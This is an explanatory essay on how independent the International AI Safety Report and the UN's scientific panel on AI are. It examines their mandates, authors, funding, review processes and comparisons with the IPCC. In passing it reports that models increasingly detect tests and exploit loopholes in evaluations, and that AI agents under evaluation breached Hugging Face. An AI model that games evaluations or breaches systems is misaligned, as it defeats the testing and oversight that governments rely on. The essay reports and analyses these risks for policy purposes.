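# Independent scientific assessment of AI risks and the national and commercial interests that press on it

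## The international bodies that assess AI risks

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) are governments' two main international sources of scientific evidence on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government commissioned the Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

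The people who run the two projects call them independent. Independence is hard to achieve in this field because the companies that build the leading AI systems hold much of the evidence about those systems, governments nominate or appoint experts and supply staff, and some of the scientists have campaigned publicly for particular policies.

### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review and weigh existing research for decision-makers, without doing new experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition of the Safety Report as a synthesis of existing research. According to its *FAQ*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the same task. The experts contribute their judgement of which studies deserve trust, how much the findings support when taken together, and where evidence is lacking.

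Primary research produces the findings that an assessment evaluates. For the scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition, the Safety Report's team drew on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The team assessed that research by deciding how far to rely on it and what to present alongside it.

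A company's safety report covers that company's own models or plans. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Other company documents give the results of tests run before a model's release. They can contain information that nobody outside the company has, which makes them valuable to assessors, but the company is writing about a product it wants to sell.

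Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up after the Bletchley summit, tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and potential for misuse. Such a test can produce new evidence about one model at one time, but it does not weigh that evidence against the rest of the literature. The institute also houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat (the staff who organise an assessment and may help to draft it), so it hosts both model testing and work on assessing the literature.

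An open letter, unlike a scientific assessment, calls for action. In one published on 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign and attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. A letter can omit such a view because the people who hold it do not sign, but an assessment that omitted it would be a poor one. Bengio signed in his own name. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN Panel's mandate is to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, which means giving evidence relevant to policy choices without recommending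 one.

### Why governments want one

Both bodies deal largely with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, from writing text and computer code to generating images. Companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. There are few of them, mostly in the United States and China. A government elsewhere that wants to examine a new model before its public release needs specialists, computing power and the developer's consent.

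Even a country with its own testing institute may also need Washington's consent to test American models before release. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph account that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Researchers can still study a model after its release, but their findings would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

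Most countries have no such institute. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks is "deeply uneven". Gill's office coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, so he has an interest in showing that the Panel is needed. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he compared 500 incident response teams in high-income countries with six in low-income ones, using figures from the World Development Report 2026. That gap is very large, but the figures are at best a rough proxy for the ability to evaluate AI models, which incident response teams do not necessarily have.

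Demand has grown as well. By Gill's count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, says that 135 leaders raised "concerns" about AI, but Gill told Goldberg only that the countries mentioned AI, "including its risks". The count is good evidence that governments are paying attention to AI, but weaker evidence that they are all worried about it.

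A shared assessment saves each government from having to review the literature alone, and gives all of them the same text before they negotiate. The UN Panel gives a similar reason for its existence. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it said that governments are making consequential decisions under great uncertainty, with conflicting evidence that often fails to reflect local conditions. But the governments that most need a shared assessment, because they cannot test models or review the research themselves, are also the least able to notice if it is slanted. This is a large part of why its authors' independence matters.

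Timing is the other reason. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to interpret. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. With the models ready, the companies had to make a decision before anyone had shown whether the danger was real, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Testing also does not reliably get easier with practice. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so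 a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence challenge". In the summary that accompanies its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The summary does not mention the drawbacks of acting too soon, which the Safety Report sets beside those of waiting. A reader who hears only about the drawbacks of delay will lean towards early action.

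An assessment can establish how much is already known, so that governments do not wait for studies that exist or act on claims that no study supports. It cannot remove the dilemma, because reviewing the literature does not create the missing evidence. How much risk of error to accept in either direction remains a political choice.

### The Safety Report since Bletchley

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed on a declaration about the risks of AI "at the 'frontier'", including misuse, loss of control and threats to cybersecurity. They also mandated a shared evidence base. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

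An interim report came out in May 2024, the same month as the second summit, in Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, in time for the summit in India. The publication dates have followed the summit calendar. This guarantees the authors an audience of ministers, but the dates have little to do with when new evidence arrives.

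Two shorter updates appeared between the full reports. The First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, was issued in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November 2025 on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Second key update*, 2025). A year is a long time in this field because AI capabilities change quickly. By the reports' own estimate, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to some that take about half an hour between the two full reports.

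More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and more than 100 experts contributed. The contributors include an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Panel members advise the chair on content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel, last updated in July 2025, their role also includes sharing and promoting the findings at home. The 2026 edition lists a secretariat of nine people at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

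The 2026 report has a narrower scope than the 2025 report, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio said the scope changed partly because these risks are highly uncertain, which makes careful analysis more useful, and partly because the report could now complement the work of the new UN Panel, which has a broader remit. The report came out in February 2026 and was still the latest edition in late November.

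### The UN Panel since the Global Digital Compact

An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed a UN panel in its final report the following year. In September 2024 the member states took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. After almost another year of negotiation, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other parties at which the panel presents its annual report.

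An open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, this time by a vote. The members are 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups, with at most two of any one nationality. They elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their inaugural meeting on 3 March and met in person for the first time in Madrid in April.

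The first report was due at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The members published it on 1 July, four months after their inaugural meeting, and called it preliminary. It covers seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and risk management. The first thematic brief came out on 21 September, in an advance unedited version, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced that the brief was about the breach of the software platform Hugging Face that summer by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. A brief about one recent event is close to the limit of what an assessment normally covers, though this one also relates the incident to wider research on AI agents.

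At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres went further, asking governments for an international framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments, common terminology and a shared understanding of emerging risks among the framework's elements. The UN Panel's purpose is to provide the last of these. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The Panel's next annual report is for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland is to host an AI summit in June.

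### The two compared

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023; commissioned by the UK | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Scope | Capabilities, emerging risks and risk management of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| Size | Over 30 writers; over 100 contributing experts in all | 40 members |
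| Chair or co-chairs | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Term | A series of editions with no stated end | A standing body; members serve three years |
| Outputs | Interim report (May 2024); full reports (January 2025, February 2026); two key updates (October and November 2025) | Annual reports, thematic briefs and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly; so far a preliminary report (July 2026) and one brief (September 2026) |

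The UN describes its Panel as the first global scientific body on AI. The Safety Report is older, so the claim depends on the word "global". Every UN member state had a say in creating the Panel, while the Safety Report grew out of a summit to which the UK invited some 30 countries. The Panel's wider membership also broadened its subject. Gill argues that risks can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from the most advanced models. The Safety Report now leaves much of that subject for others to assess. The two still overlap on loss of control, cybersecurity and the management of risks, and Bengio has a leading role in both accounts that governments receive on these topics.

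Observers often compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists have assessed climate research since 1988 and whose member governments approve the summaries of its reports. Tony Oweke earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues from experience with climate and biodiversity that such bodies can spur collective action when they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that they lose authority when they do not.

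## What it means for an assessment to be independent

An assessment of AI risks is independent to the extent that parties with a stake in its findings cannot control or unduly influence them. Anyone who calls an assessment independent has to say which party it is independent of, and at which step of the work. A body may take no money from companies and still depend on a government for its staff. Its authors may have full control of the text but no say in choosing the subject.

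Pressure on the Safety Report and the UN Panel can come from five sources: states, companies, funders, the organisation that hosts the secretariat, and the assessors' own prior commitments, such as a forecast one of them has published. The table pairs each source with six steps in making an assessment and gives an example of how the source could influence each step.

| | Setting the questions | Choosing authors | Paying for the work | Admitting evidence | Wording the findings | Timing the release |
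|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Write the mandate | Nominate or appoint | Pay, or threaten to stop | Withhold results of state testing | Amend or approve text | Fix the summit date |
| Companies | Lobby over scope | Lend employees | Donate money or computing power | Choose which test results to publish | Comment on drafts | Release results after the deadline |
| Funders | Pay for some topics only | Ask for a say in selection | Attach conditions | Finance the studies that assessors read | Ask to see drafts | Tie payment to a date |
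| Host organisation | Draft the work plan | Screen applicants | Control the budget | Collect the literature | Draft passages | Schedule publication |
| Prior commitments | Favour familiar topics | Recruit like-minded colleagues | – | Judge unwelcome studies more strictly | Choose stronger or weaker words | Hurry or delay a finding |

Each cell describes a route that may be open. Showing that someone has used it and showing that a finding changed as a result each require separate evidence.

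Under the UN Panel's rules, states have their largest say before the scientists start work and little once they are writing. The General Assembly wrote the mandate, but the Panel picks the subjects of its thematic briefs. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Assembly appointed the members. Germany, Japan and Spain help to fund the Panel (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions no role for states in admitting evidence. It says the UN does not review or approve the findings, but does not cover comments from individual governments. States also set the deadline, because each annual report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue.

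Removing one source of influence over an assessment can introduce another. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for international monitoring of loss of control over AI, favours funding independent of the frontier developers being monitored. But foundations close to governments can attach conditions to their funding, so the paper proposes contributions from many governments. This would make the monitors less dependent on any one donor but more dependent on states as a group.

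### Neutrality, impartiality, expertise and legitimacy

People often use "independent" for other virtues that an assessment can have, or lack, separately.

A neutral assessment would favour nobody's values. Members of the UN Panel have to decide what counts as a risk and what as an opportunity, and that choice involves values even if no outsider presses them. McNeil (2026) makes this point about the Panel's promise of "balanced analysis" in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that the Panel's assumptions fit a long-standing UN view of AI's global spread as inevitable and necessary. He may be right, but the Panel's forty members could share an assumption without anyone having imposed it on them.

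Impartiality concerns how a person weighs evidence, and independence concerns who could punish that person for the result. A ministry employee may weigh the studies fairly, and a tenured professor with no outside income may be biased. The UN Panel's *FAQ* does not distinguish between the two when it presents disclosure of interests as a way to keep advice "impartial and independent". Disclosure can reveal a person's ties but not how they read the studies.

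In this field, expertise often conflicts with independence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a commission of experts who work "at the cutting edge of technological development", and many such people work for frontier developers. The paper's eleven authors included Bengio, three people at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and a contractor for OpenAI. The paper proposed a "clear buffer" between the commission's experts and policymakers acting for their states, but none between the experts and companies. The authors' employers may explain that omission, or the authors may have followed the IPCC, where the pressure comes from states. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was stricter. Its expert committee would exclude anyone with current ties to industry or government, though former employees could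 join.

Finally, a body has political legitimacy when governments accept it as fair to them. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke writes that governments grant it to institutions that respond to their priorities and represent diverse national contexts. The General Assembly's vote gave the UN Panel's members some of this legitimacy, but it also gave states a say in choosing them, which made the selection somewhat less independent.

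### Independence that outsiders can check

The second edition of the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), states that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". This claim of independence may well be true, but to confirm it, a reader would need to see what commenters asked for and how the writers responded.

Tucker and colleagues found a similar gap in the UN Panel's preliminary report. The report named the donors, including the three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues added that this "is not evidence of capture". Their own article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Publishing such ties lets readers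 take them into account.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a separate body to judge companies' answers about who controls frontier AI, and would test the members' independence by asking who can remove them and who pays them. The UN Panel's *FAQ* answers neither question. The test is easy to apply and catches the crudest pressure, but it would miss a host that drafts the text, a company that withholds its data, and any prior commitments the members have.

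### The argument for independence

The case for insulating an assessment is that policymakers cannot check the evidence themselves, and many of the people who can check it have a stake in it. Readers rightly discount the testimony of interested parties, so on this argument an assessment is useful only to the extent that it is visibly insulated from those interests.

The UN Panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The Panel benefits from that finding, but the scarcity of national testing institutes supports it. Britain, which can test models, also hosts most of the Safety Report's secretariat, so a government with the skill to catch a slanted assessment may also have considerable influence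 over it. Checking is still more often laborious than impossible, because officials who cannot test a model can ask a second expert or look up whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it.

It is harder to establish how many of the qualified people have a stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, says in a footnote that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier companies, but gives no count. By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their primary positions at large American technology firms, but this leaves out shares, grants and consulting work. Interests can also pull in opposite directions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes strong incentives for frontier developers to present risks conservatively, while a researcher whose grants depend on public concern has a reason to overstate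 them.

The claim that readers rightly discount interested testimony is partly factual and partly normative. On the factual part, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) reports that people who cannot evaluate a finding judge it "by proxy", by looking at the process, the participants and the organisation's record. They tend to discount results that they think were decided by interests. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records similar concerns among governments when the UN Panel was appointed. Britain said trust in the Panel's independence was essential if its reports were to be widely used, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated. By September, one press article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times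 Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), had called the Panel "supposedly independent".

Whether readers should discount testimony from a scientist with an interest in the result depends on how often that interest would change the testimony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's scientist calls a safe model safe 98 times in 100 and an unsafe model safe 60 times in 100, while an outside scientist judges either kind correctly 90 times in 100. A policymaker who thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should become 90% confident that it is safe if the outsider says so, but 62% confident if the company's scientist does (98 divided by the sum of 98 and 60). If the company's scientist says "unsafe", the policymaker should be 95% confident that the model is unsafe (40 divided by the sum of 40 and 2), compared with 90% if the outsider says it. So readers should discount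 interested testimony when it agrees with the interest, and may have reason to give it extra weight when it does not.

Even if all of this holds, an assessment by people with ties can be useful when readers can follow its references and repeat its reasoning, so "useful only so far as it is insulated" is too strong. Oweke counts climate science among the successes even though governments approve the IPCC's summaries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* blames the IPCC's consensus structure for exposing it to governments that prefer conservative estimates. It adds that the IPCC's outputs have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections, though ordinary scientific caution could produce the same pattern.

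When readers cannot check the evidence, an assessment's findings are more trustworthy if it is insulated from national and commercial interests, and people are more likely to use those findings if they can see that it is insulated. An assessment that only looks insulated is probably the worst case, because readers will trust it more than they should.

### The objection from relevance

The main objection to independence is that governments ignore assessments they had no part in. The best-known support for this objection comes from research on environmental and agricultural policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) concluded that efforts to bring science into policy are more likely to work when they make information credible, salient and legitimate at the same time.

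Their working paper from the previous year defines the terms. Information is credible if its user thinks it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the user regards the process behind it as unbiased and fair to different interests. All three depend on the audience, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. Each also has a threshold, and a report that falls short on one will fail even if it is strong on the other two.

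Raising an assessment's credibility, relevance or legitimacy can lower one of the others. Keeping decision-makers away from the scientists protects credibility, but the scientists may then study questions that no decision-maker is asking. This happened to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which was meant for the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention. They had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy instead, because participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their countries.

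An assessment can involve its users and still be credible. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose questions for a model of the local aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do to it. Scientists from the US Geological Survey supplied the modelling expertise and a network of peer reviewers. The farmers had an obvious stake in the answer, but both they and the scientists had roles with clear limits. In parts of Texas, local managers who were ready to regulate pumping had no close links with such scientists, and lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

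This research is broad but is not a very rigorous test of cause and effect. *Volcano alert level systems* credits the 2003 article with more than 30 case studies, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied a version of the framework to health. But case studies cannot vary credibility while holding salience and legitimacy constant, and Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for balancing the three. States competing over AI also have more reason to want a particular answer than Nebraska's farmers, who draw on one aquifer and all lose if the model is wrong.

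Oweke made a similar argument about the UN Panel in June 2026. He wrote that a panel can lose its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, and that its findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if it is completely isolated. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help to define the questions and review drafts, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. These arrangements are slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, whereas the UN Panel must report every year. The Panel's leaders also have to write their own working rules without guidance from governments. Oweke wants open decisions about procedure, a range of perspectives in the reports, and rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, but he does not ask for governments to take control. The developing countries he once negotiated for had wanted a link between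 governments and the Panel, so his worry about isolation matches their position. The older environmental cases, which are unconnected to that negotiation, also support his worry.

Before the UN settled the Panel's form, Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise. Experts would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 states could then add footnotes of dissent or change the text with a two-thirds majority (27 votes). Morse and colleagues acknowledge that "indirect political influence" should make governments more likely to find the work relevant. The footnotes are the better idea because they let a government object in public without changing the experts' text. Amendments would let 27 governments overrule the experts who had read the studies.

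The objection is much stronger for some columns of the grid than for others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed because of its questions, so its failure is a good reason to give governments a voice in setting questions, and perhaps in timing, but no reason to let them select evidence or word findings. Governments may also take more notice of a text they have approved, but showing this would require comparing approved and unapproved texts on questions that governments cared about equally.

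### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a scientist at a frontier developer joins an assessment and writes that her employer's safeguards do not work. She is still not independent of the company, which pays her and can dismiss her. Her statement may nevertheless deserve more weight than an outsider's, as in the numerical example above, so readers have to judge it separately from her independence. They also need to be sure that it really goes against the company's interest. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise the model, and strict rules may suit a large company better than its smaller rivals. The same doubt applies to Ho and colleagues' proposal for an international organisation to set AI safety standards, since employees of two developers helped to write it.

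An assessment's author can have a stake in its findings even when nobody is pressing him. A professor might serve without pay and have no shares, grants or clients in the industry, but have made his name with one forecast of when AI will automate most research. A finding that the forecast is weak would damage his standing. He would pass a definition of independence that covered only outside parties, which is why the grid has a row for prior commitments. His stake could bias which forecasting studies he admits and how he words the passage about them. Excluding everyone with published views would leave hardly any experts, so it would be better for him to withdraw from that passage (recusal) or share it with a colleague who doubts the forecast. Outsiders can spot this kind of stake more easily than a financial one because the forecast is in print. The UN Panel's members must disclose professional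 and personal interests as well as financial ones, and a broad reading of "professional" would cover his.

In the last case, a government nominates someone who may comment on drafts but has no vote on the text. Nominees on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel are roughly in this position. The writers are formally independent because they can reject every comment, but their independence in practice depends on what the government can do if they refuse. A government with no other role can only try to persuade the writers, who may accept its comment because it is right. The same comment is harder to reject when it comes from the government that pays the staff. If the writers published each comment with their reply, outsiders could see which suggestions they had accepted and judge the reasons. Publishing comments and replies would not be enough for a government's nominee who sits on the UN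 Panel itself, because a full member helps decide the findings.

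## Who decides what the reports say

A government that dislikes a sentence in a draft assessment has different powers in different bodies. Its delegates can refuse to agree to a sentence in an IPCC summary. For the Safety Report, its nominee can argue with the Chair and, if that fails, ask for a dissenting footnote. The resolution that created the UN Panel gives governments no right even to see the sentence before publication.

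| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments help to set it | Chair decides | General Assembly set the limits; members choose within them |
| Writers | A bureau selects them from nominees | Chair appoints them | The 40 members, with drafting staff |
| Comments | Experts and governments, over several rounds | Outside experts, governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Members; outside experts informally |
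| Final wording | Government delegates agree the summary line by line, with authors present | Chair | Members, by "broad consensus" |
| Dissent | Authors can describe competing views in the text | Governments' nominees can have a footnote or appendix | Members need not endorse every point |
| Time taken | Six to seven years | About a year | Three to four months for the first report |

### Setting the outline

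Governments help to define the questions the IPCC assesses, and an approved outline can keep a subject out of an assessment before drafting begins. The economist Richard Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, describes a dispute over the IPCC's second assessment in the mid-1990s. Switzerland objected to a new chapter on models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the benefit of avoiding climate change, because the chapter was not in the approved outline. It did not object to another late addition, a chapter on discounting (how much weight to give future costs and benefits today). According to Tol, Swiss officials admitted in private that they did not want economists telling governments what their carbon tax should be.

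The Swiss lost, and the chapter stayed. But the IPCC later divided its work into climate science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Research that compares impacts with the cost of mitigation fits neither the impacts report nor the mitigation report, and the synthesis report that joins the three cannot add new material. Tol concludes that this structure excludes such research by default. He does not show that anyone designed it to, and his account of the private remarks is his own recollection. He also acknowledges that two later assessments did discuss the economic damage from climate change. If he is right about the structure, though, it achieved most of what the Swiss wanted without any delegate having to delete text.

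The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, gives the Chair of the Safety Report final authority over its scope, writers and content, including the wording. The Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed these rules, according to the UK government (2025). The procedures cover only the first report and call for a review before any others. But the UK government still presented the same rules in July 2025, when the second edition was under way, and the page's change log listed no changes to them. Under these rules, Bengio, the Chair, did not need any government's consent to narrow the 2026 edition to emerging risks, though he says he consulted extensively first.

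Member states confined the UN Panel's work to the non-military domain in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. Governments may get more say over the questions the Panel takes up later. Its members wrote that they would take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A long list of such tasks could leave the members little time for subjects that governments would rather avoid.

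### Writing the draft

Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and a bureau chooses among the nominees. Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes the bureau as a group of experts who look for expertise and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Tol thinks "apparatchiks" dominate it. Oweke describes the IPCC's leadership as government-appointed, which is compatible with both accounts, since a government can appoint an expert or an official. The authors work in three groups and settle differences by discussion, without voting.

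Bengio appoints the Safety Report's writers. The secretariat recruits them and advises him on whom to choose. Its staff also condense comments from the Expert Advisory Panel's roughly 30 nominees, coordinate the resulting edits, and advise on making the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio can overrule them on all of this, but they can still affect the text through how they handle the comments and edits. Most of them work at the British government's AI Security Institute.

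The writers also have wide discretion over evidence. Because the field moves quickly, the rules let them use sources that have not been peer reviewed, as long as the quality is high. Bommasani, a writer of the 2026 edition, explains that they judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it describes its methods, its limitations and opposing views. The writers can therefore cite a preprint from a frontier developer if they think well of it.

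The UN Panel's members write its report. In resolution 79/325 the UN General Assembly required candidates to commit to "meeting, drafting and reviewing". Members also serve as UN "experts on mission", outsiders who do a specific job for the organisation under its rules of conduct. As such, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This includes employers, which matters for the four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. But without any instructions, a member could still write what they already know an employer or a ministry would like.

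Three people at United Nations University, a UN research institution, helped the members draft and edit. To protect the Panel's independence, they report to the Panel on the content and language of their writing, and to the university on administrative matters. They must keep to the secretariat's timelines and share the text they produce as part of the secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads, coordinates the secretariat and provides its fundraising and communications staff.

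According to Oweke, member states did not want Gill's office to run the secretariat. UN agencies compete for mandates on AI and for shrinking donations, and some lobby governments or give them self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted support to come from across the UN system and to be limited to administration and logistics. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on "system-wide capacities". In practice, Gill's office coordinates, with staff from other agencies. The *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the secretariat also gives "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it.

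The special reporting line covers only the three drafting staff. The United Nations report also lists nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN human rights office, but does not explain what they did. Rapporteurs normally record discussions and write them up, so these nine may have worked closely on the text. Some of their agencies have their own AI programmes.

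This leaves the origin of some passages uncertain. For example, the members wrote that frontier developers, governments and scientists need more sustained dialogue, and that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for hosting it. The UN would gain from such a platform, but there is no evidence that its staff suggested the idea. The members could easily have reached this view themselves, since they had just listed the existing summits and conferences and found them partial and ad hoc. A record of who proposed the passage would resolve the uncertainty.

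### Comments on the draft

Governments and experts comment on IPCC drafts in several rounds of outside review. Oweke thinks the one great merit of the IPCC's long cycle is that it leaves time for thorough review.

The Safety Report's writers send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then a consolidated draft to the governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings. Its members "provided technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. The writers and the Chair consider all the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

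Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2024 rules make no provision for company reviewers. They are useful because a developer's staff can spot errors about their own systems that nobody else would notice. But they can also press for softer wording about those systems, and the writers alone decide whether a comment is a genuine correction or an attempt to protect a product.

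At least five of the roughly 30 civil society organisations listed as outside reviewers, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, employed someone who helped to write the report. Two of the senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the UN Panel. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that when the Safety Report and the UN Panel agree, their conclusions are not entirely independent.

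The UN Panel's first report had much less time for review. Its members, who have other jobs, met in person for three days and held more than 60 virtual meetings in the three months after their first meeting. In their account of the process, they describe exchanges among themselves but mention no outside review of the draft. They present the report as a foundation for later "wider consultation with external experts". The resolution allows the Panel to consult such experts informally, so some may have read parts of the text earlier. Governments can formally respond only when the co-chairs present their updates to the General Assembly.

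### The last word on a sentence

After the IPCC's authors finish writing, government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors are present and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report, which gives them a strong defence against false sentences. Their defence against the removal of true sentences is weaker, because a delegate can ask for a finding to be cut without claiming that it is wrong.

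Governments removed such a finding from the 2014 summary on mitigation. Since the early 1990s, economists had argued that countries would struggle to agree on binding targets for cutting emissions. Each country benefits when others cut their emissions, even if it doesn't cut its own, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and no world government can make them do it. Most later research supported this prediction. According to Tol, the second-to-last draft of the summary described this research with "stark clarity and brevity", but the passage "did not survive contact with government representatives". By then, governments had been trying to negotiate binding targets for about 20 years.

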